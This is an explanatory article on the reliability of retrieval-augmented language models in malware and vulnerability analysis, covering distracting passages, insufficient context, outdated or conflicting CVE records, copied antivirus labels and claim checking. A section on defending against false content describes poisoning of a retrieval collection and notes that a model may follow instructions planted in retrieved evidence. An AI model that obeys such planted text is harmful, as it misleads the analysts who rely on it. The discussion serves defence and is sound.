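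A search query can include doubtful aliases, because the worst result is usually an irrelevant report. In the answer, however, the model should keep the name that each report uses and state which source equates it with another. For example, some vendors track APT38 as a separate group, while others include it in Lazarus. If one report attributes an attack to Lazarus and another to APT38, keeping both names lets the analyst see that the reports may not be making the same claim.

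## When does retrieved text make an analysis worse?

Retrieved text can harm an answer in two ways. Irrelevant text can mislead the model, for example when the question is about CVE-2031-40817 and the model receives the record for CVE-2031-40877. Relevant text can also be insufficient, like record D, the invented vendor report that gives no technique number. In either case the answer can be worse than a closed-book one, as happened to GPT-5 on ATT&CK techniques in CTIConnect. One small experiment looked for this effect in explanations of malware.

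### Explaining VirusTotal reports with and without retrieval

VirusTotal is an online service that scans files with many antivirus programs and publishes a structured report on each file. In *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Explainable Malware Analysis*, Ng and Milani Fard (2026) tested whether retrieval helps a language model explain these reports. Their dataset had 1,702 reports, containing evidence such as the Windows functions a program called and the registry entries it changed. They prompted the model for a ten-part explanation that included a verdict, the indicators of compromise, a summary of the behaviour, the malware family and recommended actions.

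In one setup, the model received only the report. In the other, it also received passages from 26 documents, which included ATT&CK, lists of malware families, CVE records and VirusTotal's own documentation. The system cut these into chunks of 1,024 tokens and searched them with dense retrieval, keeping the closest chunks that reached a similarity of 0.5. The team tried two encoders, the small MiniLM and OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, with three language models:

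| Model | No retrieval | Retrieval with MiniLM | Retrieval with text-embedding-3-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT OSS (21 billion parameters) | 0.8407 | 0.8184 | 0.8493 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) | 0.8617 | 0.8583 | 0.8582 |
| GPT-5.1 | 1.0000 | 0.8778 | 0.9047 |

The numbers are BERTScores, which measure how similar two texts are in meaning. BERTScore gives each token a vector that depends on its context, pairs each token with its closest match in the other text, and averages the similarities. Identical texts score 1.

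Five of the six scores with retrieval are lower than the same model's score without it. Ng and Milani Fard conclude that retrieval frequently makes explanations worse. They argue that a VirusTotal report already contains the important behaviour, so explaining it is mainly a matter of picking out the facts that matter and needs little outside knowledge. In their view, adding generic descriptions of malware distracts the model from the evidence.

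### What did the score measure?

The team used GPT-5.1's explanation without retrieval as the reference text, so that setting scores exactly 1.0000 against itself. Every other score measures how closely an explanation matches GPT-5.1's, and nobody checked whether GPT-5.1 was right. A model's score could fall if retrieval led it to add a correct technique number that GPT-5.1 had left out, and would rise if it invented the same internet address as GPT-5.1.

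The drops for GPT-5.1 itself are especially hard to interpret. A language model rarely writes the same long text twice, so a second GPT-5.1 explanation without retrieval would probably have scored below 1 as well. The team reports no such repeat, so it is unclear how much of the drops came from retrieval.

That leaves four comparisons. Ng and Milani Fard consider differences of 0.01 to 0.02 meaningful, and only GPT OSS with MiniLM changed that much, falling by 0.022. GPT OSS rose by 0.009 with the larger encoder, and DeepSeek-R1 changed by less than 0.004 with either.

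The setup also made distraction likely. The team set a permissive similarity threshold to expose distracting passages, and used neither lexical search nor a reranker, which might have replaced some of them with better ones. By default, MiniLM encodes only the first 256 tokens of a text, so unless the team changed that setting, its vectors left out about three quarters of each full chunk. Poor search may therefore have caused the one clear drop.

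When the model already had a detailed report, adding loosely filtered passages changed its explanations but did not clearly improve this score. It is still unknown whether the explanations became less accurate. To find out, analysts would have to mark the statements in both versions as right or wrong.

### Is explaining a report only signal extraction?

The argument about signal extraction could be right even though the score is a poor test of it. If an analyst asks which registry key a program changed, the answer is in the report, and an ATT&CK page can't improve it. But the ten-part prompt also included questions about the malware family and recommended actions, and those answers can depend on outside knowledge. Giving a technique number also depends on outside knowledge, unless the model has already learned the ATT&CK catalogue.

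A better test comes from business software. *TILES* (Sriram, Nagrecha and Gao, 2026) sorted 42 tasks by where the answer could be found and scored answers against lists of required facts. Five models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, attempted each task with and without 25 retrieved passages.

| Where the answer is | Tasks | Average change with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Only in one company's own systems | 14 | +64.3 points |
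| In public documentation | 17 | +18.1 points |
| In the prompt | 11 | +0.5 points |

Explaining a detailed VirusTotal report is most like the last row. The models scored about 96% on these tasks without retrieval, so it was unnecessary, as Ng and Milani Fard would predict. Their scores had much more room to fall than to rise, but adding 25 passages didn't lower them on average. The test is small, and the company that ran it also built the retrieval system.

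Retrieval lowered Claude Opus 4.8's score from 98.8% to 90.8% on a group of six tasks about manufacturing data, while the other four models improved. Sriram and colleagues think the retrieved passages distracted the model on questions it could already answer without them.

### How irrelevant passages distract a model

Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, developed a way to measure how distracting a passage is. They gave a model a question and a passage without the answer, and told it to output "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage didn't answer the question. The score is the probability that the model answers anyway:

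distracting effect = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | question, passage)

They called passages above 0.8 hard distractors and those below 0.2 weak ones. They then combined each kind with a passage that did contain the answer. The table gives accuracy for four of their seven models:

| Model | Right passage only | With a weak distractor | With a hard distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.6% | 79.4% | 71.5% |
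| Qwen 2.5 7B | 82.4% | 80.4% | 73.7% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 84.1% | 81.5% | 73.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.1% | 80.1% | 75.2% |

Adding one hard distractor to the prompt lowered the scores of all seven models by 5.9 to 11.5 points, even though the right answer was also in the prompt. In one example, the question was which film features the song "On the Road Again". The right passage named *Honeysuckle Rose*, but the distractor described a popular misconception that the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*, and a small Falcon model gave that film as its answer.

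Passages that gave a wrong answer in uncertain terms were, on average, the most distracting of the four kinds of generated distractor. Threat reports contain many uncertain statements, such as that an attack "may be linked to" a certain group.

Better search doesn't fully solve the problem. The irrelevant passages that ranked highest were also the most distracting, and adding a reranker made the irrelevant passages near the top even more distracting. A passage that the reranker wrongly ranks as relevant is likely to mislead the language model too. Reranking may still help overall, because the measurement covers only the remaining irrelevant passages and not the useful ones that the reranker moves up.

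Completely unrelated text can also reduce accuracy, at least in small models. In *The Intrusion Pathway* by Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), putting "Computers are useful" before "The capital of Germany is" lowered a model's score for "Berlin". The team traced part of the effect to a few attention heads, which control which earlier words a model draws on. The extra sentence made these heads draw less on the question and more on the irrelevant words. Blocking about ten heads from reading the added text recovered 57% of the lost accuracy on average. This fix requires access to the model's internal workings.

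A greater risk for malware analysis is a retrieved passage that is true but about a different subject. *MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models on multiple-choice questions that they could already answer, adding a true passage about a different entity, date or place. The models switched to the wrong answer suggested by the passage in 29.3% of cases. The figure was 73.6% when the entities shared a name, which suggests that retrieving reports on similarly named malware is risky. When the prompt also contained the right passage, the average rate fell to 0.9%.

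### Why more passages can lead to worse answers

Retrieving more passages makes it more likely that the right one is included, but it also adds passages that look relevant but aren't. *Long-Context LLMs Meet RAG* (Jin, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) varied the number of passages given to four models, using BM25 or the dense encoder E5 for retrieval. E5 was the better search method, with a recall at 40 of 0.90 against 0.73 for BM25. Yet as passages were added, accuracy with E5 rose and then fell or levelled off, while accuracy with BM25 mostly kept rising or fell only slightly.

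In an experiment to isolate the cause, models received one correct passage and a growing number of wrong ones. Accuracy generally fell as the number of wrong passages grew, and those from better search methods lowered it more than those from BM25 or random selection. Gemini 1.5 Pro handled random passages well, but not wrong passages closely related to the question.

In the VirusTotal experiment, by contrast, the weaker encoder, MiniLM, did more harm to GPT OSS. The two results are compatible, because Jin and colleagues always included the right passage, while MiniLM may have found fewer useful passages.

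*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) separates the effect of prompt length from the effect of similar text more clearly. Five small models, with at most 3 billion parameters each, had to find the value for a given key. With neutral filler in the prompt, four kept at least 97% accuracy up to 4,000 tokens, and one did so up to 32,000. When the filler had the same format as the evidence, accuracy fell to between 11% and 21% at 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. A prompt full of CVE records has the same problem because the records all look alike, though larger models probably handle it better.

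Larger models have trouble with long inputs too. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 26 models on 32,000 and 128,000 tokens of documents. All of them were less accurate at the longer length, by a median of 10.4 points. Most also fabricated more answers about things that did not exist in the documents. For GLM 4.5 Air, the rate of such fabrications rose from 3.4% to 12.4%.

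### Relevant but insufficient

In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue for measuring whether retrieved text is sufficient rather than whether it is relevant. They call text sufficient if it contains enough information for a plausible answer to the question, and insufficient if it is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory. The answer doesn't have to be correct, so a false report can be sufficient.

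People labelled 115 questions with their retrieved text in this way and found the text insufficient for 52 of them. Models should usually have declined to answer those 52, but they often gave a wrong answer instead:

| Model | Wrong | Declined | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.4% | 50.0% | 9.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.5% | 53.8% | 9.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 34.6% | 55.8% | 9.6% |
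| GPT-4o | 15.4% | 61.5% | 23.1% |

When the retrieved text was sufficient to answer the question, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was wrong only 3.2% of the time. The models tested are from 2024, and the sample is small.

It is harder to tell whether the retrieved text caused the wrong answers. Rashtchian and Juan (2025), two members of the team, report in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* that Gemma answered 10.2% of questions wrongly with no context and 66.1% with insufficient context. Comparing these figures probably exaggerates the effect of the retrieved text, because the first appears to cover all the questions while the second covers only those for which the retrieved text was insufficient, and those questions may have been harder.

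In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) made a fairer comparison by giving nine models the same 1,188 questions with and without search. Half the questions, such as who won the 2030 World Cup, had no answer. Search raised accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%. Models declined to answer about 54% of the unanswerable questions without search and 48% with it. One small model, Hermes3-3B, accounts for more than half of that fall, and the average for the other eight fell only from 52.7% to 50.2%.

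The content of the retrieved documents made a much bigger difference. When all the informative documents indicated that an unanswerable question had no answer, six models declined to answer 89% to 99% of the time. When all of them seemed to support an answer, the models declined only 16% to 20% of the time. Threat reports are probably closer to the second case, since vendors write more about what they found than about what they couldn't determine.

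### What do the remedies cost?

Ng and Milani Fard recommend skipping retrieval when the report is sufficient. It makes more sense to decide this for each question than for each report. A model can list the registry changes from the report alone, then look up an ATT&CK entry to assign a technique number. If the system wrongly skips a search, the model may answer from memory instead.

They also recommend strict limits on k, the number of retrieved chunks. A strict limit removes distractors but can also remove evidence. In the incident-log study by Cadet and colleagues, recall was much lower with one chunk than with seven. As a simpler change, Jin and colleagues suggest putting the best passage first, the second best last and the weakest in the middle, because models tend to use the middle of a long prompt least. This order made almost no difference with a few passages but helped consistently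 with many.

A sufficiency check uses a language model to judge whether the evidence is enough before another model answers. Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with the human labels on 93% of 115 questions. Joren and colleagues don't recommend declining whenever the check fails, because leading models still answered 35% to 62% of such questions correctly on larger datasets, often from memory. They combined the check with the model's confidence in its answer to decide when to decline, which raised accuracy on the questions the model answered by up to 10%. A malware analyst has reason to be stricter, because a correct answer from memory still lacks supporting evidence.

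If the check fails, the system can also search again. Google Research's *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's Agentic RAG* describes a system that keeps searching until it has enough context. This helps when one document gives only a server's ID and another gives its specifications. But Xie and colleagues found that searching doubled the average computation per correct response. Searching vendor reports also can't recover a fact that exists only in the sample's hidden code.

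Telling a model that it may decline to answer is simple and moderately effective. In six models, this instruction raised the share of unanswerable questions that the models declined from 50.2% to 60.2%, but lowered accuracy on answerable questions from 71.4% to 69.9%. Permission to ignore the retrieved text may help less. In *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026), a model with 3 billion parameters scored 19.5% without retrieval and 12.0% with it. When the prompt allowed the model to rely on its own knowledge instead of the retrieved text, it scored 12.5%.

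Wang and colleagues tested a stricter instruction, to use only passages that apply to the question and otherwise decline:

| What the prompt contained | Correct, ordinary prompt | Correct, strict prompt | Declined, strict prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only a true passage about the wrong thing | 56.8% | 7.0% | 77.9% |
| Only the right passage | 98.7% | 91.3% | – |

The large drop in correct answers in the first row is acceptable in malware analysis, because nothing in the prompt supported those answers. The problem is in the second row, where the models gave fewer correct answers even though they had the evidence.

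Training can also help with irrelevant text. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) found that irrelevant documents reduced its model's scores by 30–40%, and that training on questions with such documents cut the drop to 10%. Teaching a model to decline to answer seems harder. Joren and colleagues trained a small Mistral model to answer "I don't know" to some questions with insufficient text. On one dataset, the share of questions it declined then fell from 11.8% to 2.2%, and its wrong answers rose from 59.4% to 74.8%.

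### When the right answer is "not determined"

In this invented example, an analyst has a packed Windows program. Static tools find three imports and almost no readable text, because packing hides the real code. In a five-minute sandbox run, the program starts, waits and exits without connecting to anything. The analyst asks which server it contacts and which malware family it belongs to.

Dense retrieval finds a vendor report on a family called Greyfinch. According to the report, which is accurate, Greyfinch arrives as a packed program, waits before acting and then contacts update1.example. A model could easily conclude, without support, that the sample is Greyfinch and contacts update1.example. Many unrelated programs are packed and wait before acting, and the address comes from other files.

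A general sufficiency check could miss the error, because the retrieved text contains a plausible answer. The check also has to establish whether the text is about the file being analysed, and models aren't reliable at that. In the *MisleadQA* tests, they recognised only 62% of passages about the wrong entity, date or place as inapplicable, although every passage stated its subject explicitly. A system that labels each item with its source can require evidence from the sample for any claim about what the program does.

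| Question | Available evidence | Supported answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is the program packed? | Three imports and almost no readable text | Probably |
| Did it contact a server in the sandbox? | No connections in a five-minute run | No |
| Which server is it built to contact? | No address in the readable text; the real code is hidden | Not determined |
| Which family is it? | Packing and a delay, which many families share | Not determined |

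"Not determined" is different from "none". Reporting that the program has no control server would be as unsupported as naming update1.example, and could lead a defender to stop looking for a server.

The answer is more useful if it also includes a way to settle the question. The analyst could copy the program's memory after it unpacks itself, or run it for longer on a machine that looks less like a sandbox. Retrieval can help by finding instructions for the packer used. Once the tools can read the real code, the analyst can ask both questions again.

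A system that declines too often wastes an analyst's time, so developers also need to measure how often it declines. Wang and colleagues recommend reporting correct, misled and declined answers together. If a test scores both "not determined" and a wrong address as zero, guessing can only raise a model's score.

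## What happens when the retrieved evidence is false, outdated or contradictory?

A retrieved passage can be about the right vulnerability, contain a complete answer and still be wrong. Record A in the invented collection lists HarborMail Server versions before 4.2 as vulnerable to CVE-2031-40817. Suppose the vendor later finds that its first fix was incomplete and changes the record to "before 4.2.3". A system that indexed the old text will wrongly report an administrator's 4.2.1 server as safe and cite record A as evidence.

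That answer is faithful, meaning the retrieved text supports it. Faithfulness is usually scored as the fraction of an answer's claims that follow from the retrieved text. The answer about version 4.2.1 would score a perfect 1, because the formula doesn't measure whether the retrieved text is true.

### How much harm does false text do?

Yang, Ma and Du (2026), in *RAGStress*, measured the harm by corrupting a collection on purpose. They used a language model to turn 14,042 exam questions into short reference articles containing the right answers, and then to write 12 altered versions of each article. Five models answered 700 of the questions, with up to five retrieved articles per question:

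| What the model received | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4 | DeepSeek R1 | Qwen3-32B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieved text | 78.6% | 86.7% | 77.1% | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Correct articles | 99.7% | 99.4% | 99.9% | 100.0% | 98.6% |
| Articles with a false answer | 74.7% | 52.2% | 50.4% | 29.9% | 27.2% |
| A mixture, about 79% altered | 95.0% | 82.4% | 91.3% | 81.6% | 74.7% |

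All five models scored lower with false articles than with no articles, although the drop for Claude Opus 4.6 was within the margin of error. Qwen3-32B answered more questions correctly than Opus without articles, but the false articles misled it far more often. Every model scored nearly 100% with correct articles, so a test using only those would not have shown this difference. The mixed set of articles did less harm, partly because some were correct and partly because many of the altered ones didn't give a false answer.

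Threat analysis may be harder than this test in two ways. The models could overrule some false articles because they had learned the answers in training, but they can't have learned about a vulnerability published last week. Articles with mistyped numbers did little harm, with scores of 88% to 97%, but those articles still marked the correct option, whereas in a vulnerability record the mistyped number may itself be the answer.

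### When a record changes after indexing

*Tug-of-War within A Decade* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 30,000 of the roughly 200,000 vulnerability records from the past decade have changed since publication. If a system adds each new version without deleting the old one, both can end up in the same prompt.

*HoH* (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of mixing outdated and current passages, using facts that had changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia. The prompt gave the current date and the date each document was last changed, and told the model to prefer the latest information. Even so, adding outdated passages to current ones lowered performance by at least 20%. When the search found only outdated passages, the models did worse than when it found nothing relevant, because they gave confident wrong answers instead of saying they didn't know.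 The models date from 2024 and had 7 to 70 billion parameters, so current ones may use dates better.

Keeping only the current version of each record in the main index is safer than making the model choose between versions. The system can store old versions separately for questions about a record's history. When a question names a CVE number, the system can also fetch the official record directly from its source, since even a well-kept index goes out of date between updates.

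### Training a model to prefer the new version

Zhou and colleagues' paper, published in April 2026, tries to solve the problem with better search and extra training. It defines a knowledge conflict as a discrepancy or contradiction between what a model learned in training and what it receives in the prompt. For example, a model might have learned "before 4.2" and then retrieve "before 4.2.3". The method, called CRVA-TGRAG, has six steps:

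1. Download the official CVE records and identify those that have changed.
2. Have a language model compare the old and new text of each changed record and summarise the differences.
3. Split the collection where the meaning shifts sharply, so that each record stays in one chunk where possible, and attach the CVE number to the chunk.
4. Search with BM25 and dense retrieval. BM25 apparently gets three quarters of the weight, because the questions contain CVE numbers.
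5. Fine-tune a small language model on pairs of old and new text, with the new text marked as preferred.
6. Give this model the question and the retrieved text.

The paper calls this "teacher-guided" by analogy with a teacher who shows students what has changed in a new edition of a textbook. Step 5 uses a standard technique called direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the model to lower this loss:

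loss = −ln σ( β · [ ln( π(new) / π₀(new) ) − ln( π(old) / π₀(old) ) ] )

Here π(new) is the probability that the model in training gives the new text, π₀(new) is the probability the original model gives it, and β is a scaling factor. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. At the start the two models are identical, so the bracket is 0 and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the new text and halves that of the old, the loss with β = 1 falls to 0.22.

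For data, the team collected 3,332 records from before 2024 that had changed by the end of that year, and kept the 1,060 with high severity. (The paper's introduction gives the size of the dataset as 1,260.) The comparison included five models without retrieval, the same models with more detailed prompts, and a basic RAG system. The main results were:

| Method | Model | Faithfulness | Context recall | Answer correctness |
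|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | GPT-4o mini | – | – | 0.32 |
| Preference training, no retrieval | Mistral | – | – | 0.24 |
| Basic RAG | GPT-4o mini | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.28 |
| Improved search | GPT-4o mini | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.83 |
| Improved search and preference training | Llama 3 8B | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.83 |
| Improved search and preference training | Mistral | 0.76 | 0.46 | 0.88 |

Context recall, the share of the reference answer that the retrieved text supports, was near zero for basic RAG, yet its faithfulness was 0.70. Its relevance score was only 0.01, so many of its answers probably didn't address the question at all, and the result is not clear evidence of faithful but wrong answers.

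Better search accounts for most of the improvement, since it raised GPT-4o mini's correctness from 0.28 to 0.83. The benefit of preference training is less certain. Without retrieval, the trained models scored below all five untrained ones. With retrieval, they matched or beat GPT-4o mini, but the team didn't test the same small models with improved search and no preference training. The paper also doesn't describe a separate set of test records, so the trained models may have seen some of the answers during training.

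The paper's introduction swaps the names of its two main results. According to its results table, faithfulness rose from 0.49 to 0.76 and correctness from 0.36 to 0.88. The 0.36 came from Claude 3.5 Haiku without retrieval, so the two correctness scores come from different models as well as different methods.

The method also leaves several kinds of conflict unresolved. Preferring the newer text helps only if that text is right. If a record changes again after training, the model may favour a version that is now out of date. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that sources of CVE data contradict one another, but avoid the problem by using only official data. The model has learned to reject older versions, which does not help it choose between two current databases that disagree.

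### When databases disagree about affected versions

*Exploring Early Vulnerability Analysis via Automatic Identification of Vulnerability-Introducing Commits* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the US National Vulnerability Database with the history of open-source C and C++ programs, tracing each flaw by hand to the code change that introduced it. In 85% of the records compared, the database's list of affected versions began too early, in one case by almost 27 years (9,765 days). Descriptions often name only the version that fixed a flaw, so the database's analysts tend to mark every earlier version as affected. The database's maintainers corrected all 16 errors the team reported.

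The comparison covered only flaws whose origin the team's software had also identified correctly, so the 85% figure may not apply to the whole database. Listing too many versions errs on the side of caution, but it can still lead a defender to repair a program that never had the flaw.

Databases can also disagree because they describe different things. The National Vulnerability Database adds information about affected platforms, while GitHub's advisories and the Open Source Vulnerabilities database list software packages and their versions (*A Ground-Truth-Based Evaluation of Vulnerability Detection Across Multiple Ecosystems*, 2026). *The Distributed Open-Source Vulnerability Ecosystem* (2026) notes that suppliers sometimes backport a security fix, applying it to an older version with little or no change to the version number.

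Suppose a Linux distributor backports the HarborMail fix to its own copy of version 4.1. The official record lists everything before 4.2.3 as vulnerable, while the distributor lists its 4.1 package as fixed. Both entries are correct for the software they describe. A model that relies only on the official record will give the distributor's customers the wrong answer. It should report both entries with their sources and prompt the user for the build the organisation runs.

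Severity ratings also vary between sources. Zhang, Massacci and Zhang (2026), in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities*, compared the National Vulnerability Database with 266 organisations that issue CVE numbers. For 73% of these organisations, the median record differed from the database's version on at least one of the eight ratings behind the severity score. Some differences are legitimate. For example, a distributor may reasonably give a flaw a lower score if its default settings make an attack harder.

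Readers can also mistake a missing score for agreement. Analysts at the database told the team that when it publishes no score, readers may assume that it accepts the issuer's. When the team counted such cases as agreement, the share of organisations whose scores typically differed from the database's fell from 73% to 48%, even though the database had not scored those cases.

### When labels and conclusions spread by copying

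A dozen antivirus products in a VirusTotal report may give a file the same family name without having reached that conclusion independently. Joyce, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *ClarAVy*, explain that some products license the same scanning engine, some belong to the same company, and some copy other products' results. Their tool, ClarAVy, works out a file's family from such reports, and counts products with a known relationship as one vote when they give the same name.

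A fixed list of related antivirus products will miss some relationships. In *Rank-1 Similarity Matrix Decomposition For Modeling Changes in Antivirus Consensus Through Time*, Joyce, Raff and Nicholas (2022) describe an earlier study by Zhu and colleagues that rescanned 14,000 malware samples daily for over a year and concluded that label copying was widespread. Joyce, Raff and Nicholas analyzed 25 million VirusTotal reports and found that direct links such as copying explain less of the agreement between products than researchers had thought, and that the relationships change quickly.

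A model can also copy a conclusion from an earlier report on the same sample. Suppose an analyst writes that the packed program from the last section is "probably Greyfinch". The model retrieves this note and writes "Greyfinch" in its own report, without the "probably". If the system then indexes the model's report, the next search will find two documents that name Greyfinch, even though nobody has unpacked the program.

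Zeltser (2026), in *AI-Assisted Malware Analysis Tips*, recommends hiding earlier reports from an AI agent for this reason. He also suggests describing the sample in neutral terms, because the agent may adopt a verdict that the wording implies. This advice is based on his experience as an analyst, not on an experiment. Earlier reports are still useful, particularly if they list the sample's exact hash, so a sensible compromise is to have the agent analyse the sample before comparing its findings with the reports.

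### Why two copies are no better than one report

A small calculation shows how much copying matters. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that a sample is Greyfinch. A vendor would name Greyfinch 80% of the time if the sample really is Greyfinch, and 20% of the time if it isn't. Because the two possibilities start out equally likely, the new probability is:

P(Greyfinch | reports) = P(reports | Greyfinch) / [ P(reports | Greyfinch) + P(reports | not Greyfinch) ]

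| Reports that name Greyfinch | Probability if it is Greyfinch | Probability if it isn't | Resulting probability of Greyfinch |
|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 0.8 | 0.2 | 80% |
| Two independent reports | 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 | 94% |
| Two reports, the second always a copy | 0.8 | 0.2 | 80% |
| Two reports, the second a copy half the time | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 | 86% |

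A second independent report reduces the chance of error from 20% to 6%, while any number of copies of the first report leaves it at 20%. In the last row, the second vendor copies half the time and otherwise makes its own judgement, so the chance of error is between 6% and 20%.

Reports count as independent only if a mistake in one doesn't make the same mistake more likely in the other. Two vendors' reports can fail this test even if neither copied the other, for example if both rely on the same misleading sandbox log. Shared origins can also change the result of a majority vote. If three products that share an engine classify a sample as Greyfinch and two unrelated products assign it to another family, Greyfinch wins by three votes to two. If the shared engine gets only one vote, Greyfinch loses by two to one.

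### Defending against false content

Samples and public sources can contain text meant to mislead the model. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 135 studies of the security of RAG systems, including 64 mainly about attacks and 56 mainly about defences. In 42 of the attack studies, the attacker acts on the content before retrieval, but only four of the defences work mainly at that stage. These counts suggest that researchers have neglected checking what enters the collection, though they don't show how often attacks occur.

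Admission rules specify which sources a system may index and how it may use each one. For example, a system might accept claims about which software versions are affected only from official records and vendor advisories, and use forum posts only to suggest further searches. It should label reports written by a model and never count them as independent evidence.

Provenance is a record of where each passage came from. For threat reports, it should include the source the publisher relied on, because two reports may repeat the same third report. Xu and colleagues describe methods that trace a wrong answer to the passages that caused it, so an operator can remove them. Zeltser says that when a claim proves wrong, the agent should recheck every conclusion that relied on it. Provenance makes this recheck possible, but it can't show that a passage is true.

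Each passage also needs the dates it was published, last revised and indexed. In Ouyang and colleagues' tests, models still made errors when the prompt included dates, so the software should use the dates to replace outdated records before it sends any passages to the model.

Other defences examine passages after the search, and many flag text that is unusual or conflicts with most of the other results. Xu and colleagues warn that these checks work less well when false text is fluent and fits the rest of the collection. Majority voting can also fail in threat analysis, because one newly corrected record may be right while ten reports repeat the old version.

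RobustRAG, one of the systems in the survey, processes each passage separately and then combines the answers. This lets its developers calculate certified accuracy, the share of questions it is guaranteed to answer correctly as long as false passages stay within a set limit. Certified accuracy was 69–71% on one multiple-choice test but only 31–38% on RQA, a related test without answer options. The guarantee requires enough good evidence to outweigh the bad. Processing passages separately would be a poor fit for the incident-log questions in Cadet and colleagues' study, where the model had to combine alerts, logins and downloads.

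Xu and colleagues caution against ranking defences by their published scores, because the studies assume different attackers and measure different things. They also found that few studies test a defence against an attacker who knows how it works.

A system should also separate data from instructions. It should pass text from samples and reports to the model as labelled evidence, and take instructions only from the analyst and the system's operator. The model may still follow instructions in the labelled evidence, because it processes everything as text. Ordinary software outside the model should therefore control which tools it can use. Even if the separation were perfect, the model could still repeat a false claim from the evidence.

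The last defence limits the damage if the others fail. Zeltser recommends running the agent in an isolated lab, with a saved clean copy of each machine and only the network connections the agent needs. The agent should also ask the analyst for approval before it uploads a file, installs a tool or runs the sample.

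## How are the model's claims checked, and how many lack support?

A model can receive accurate evidence and still write claims that the evidence doesn't support, so many systems check the answer before an analyst sees it. In two published audits, the share of unsupported claims was 2.6% in explanations of single functions and 79% in reports on one Android device. Some checks test only the form of a claim, others look it up in a catalogue, and a few compare it with the code.

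### LCC-LLM's validation algorithm

LCC-LLM, the Windows malware system from Pedraza Pohlenz and colleagues, runs a validation algorithm on each finished response:

1. Extract every indicator from the response: ATT&CK, CVE, CWE and CAPEC numbers, severity codes, IP addresses, hashes, web and email addresses, and port numbers.
2. Validate each indicator and label it verified, valid but unverified, or invalid.
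3. Score the response on five qualities: information density, complete structure, lack of repetition, sensible length, and alignment with the evidence.
4. Combine the five scores into a weighted total.
5. Accept the response if the total reaches an upper threshold. If it reaches only a lower threshold, have the model write the response again with feedback. Otherwise, build the response from a validated template.
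6. Attach the verified indicators, technique numbers, suspicious functions and code evidence to the final response.

The labels help an analyst see which indicators to distrust. But step 1 extracts only claims with a recognisable form, so a malware family name or a plain statement such as "the program steals passwords" gets no label. In step 2, the validation function receives only the indicator, not the retrieved text or the tool output, so as published it can confirm that a technique number is real but not that the sample uses the technique.

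Only one of the five qualities concerns evidence, and the paper gives no weights or thresholds. With equal weights, a report with no support could score 0.8 out of 1 if it got full marks on the other four. The algorithm also doesn't send rewritten responses back to step 1, so any indicator the model adds in the rewrite gets no label.

### A real technique number that the sample doesn't support

Suppose a model writes a report on the invented program that injects code into another running program. The retrieved material includes record A and the vendor report on Greyfinch. In this version, the vendor report also describes a registry Run key, a Windows setting that starts a program at login. The sample's decompiled code is readable and complete. It contains the injection code and the string "CVE-2031-40817", but no code that writes to the registry and no internet address.

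| Claim in the report | Does it have a valid form? | Is it in the catalogues or retrieved text? | What does the sample contain? | Supported? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injects code (T1055) | Yes | Yes | The four calls, all acting on the same target | Yes |
| Starts at login through a Run key (T1547.001) | Yes | Yes | No code that writes a Run key | No |
| Exploits CVE-2031-40817 | Yes | Yes | The number, but no code that sends an attack | No |
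| Contacts update1.example | Yes | Yes | No address | No |
| Belongs to the Greyfinch family | No fixed form | Yes | Injection, which many families use | No |

All four claims with a fixed form pass a format check, and all five claims match something in the catalogues or the retrieved text, but only one is supported. T1547.001 is a real technique number, and the model describes the technique correctly, so a stricter format check wouldn't help.

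Pedraza Pohlenz and colleagues print raw model output that contains a similar case. The model listed T1547 among a sample's techniques, then added that it "might not be directly applicable here" without further evidence. It also called the technique Privilege Escalation, which is the name of a tactic, instead of Boot or Logon Autostart Execution. A format check would accept the number despite the caveat and the wrong name.

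MEVINCE, by She and colleagues, finds techniques in written malware reports and has a stricter rule. Each claim must cite passages that describe observed behaviour of the malware under analysis, or an explicit capability if the rule for that technique allows it. Background information, advice to defenders and hypotheses are not enough. If the model accepts a technique without a valid citation, the program changes the verdict to "abstain" and records what evidence is missing or conflicting. The same rule would work for a malware sample if citations had to point to code or sandbox events. T1547.001 would then fail in the invented report because the model would have no code instruction to cite.

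### When a model checks its own answer

Asking the model to check its own draft is easier than building a separate validator. *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) introduced a widely used method with four steps:

1. The model drafts an answer.
2. It writes questions that could expose mistakes in the draft.
3. It answers each question and compares the result with the draft.
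4. It writes a corrected answer.

Because the same model performs every step, the method assumes that a model can find its own mistakes when prompted suitably. This is plausible for some errors, since a model may answer a short, direct question correctly after getting the same point wrong in a long report. But *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that without outside data, the model may confirm a wrong answer, particularly in specialised fields where it needs detailed and recent information.

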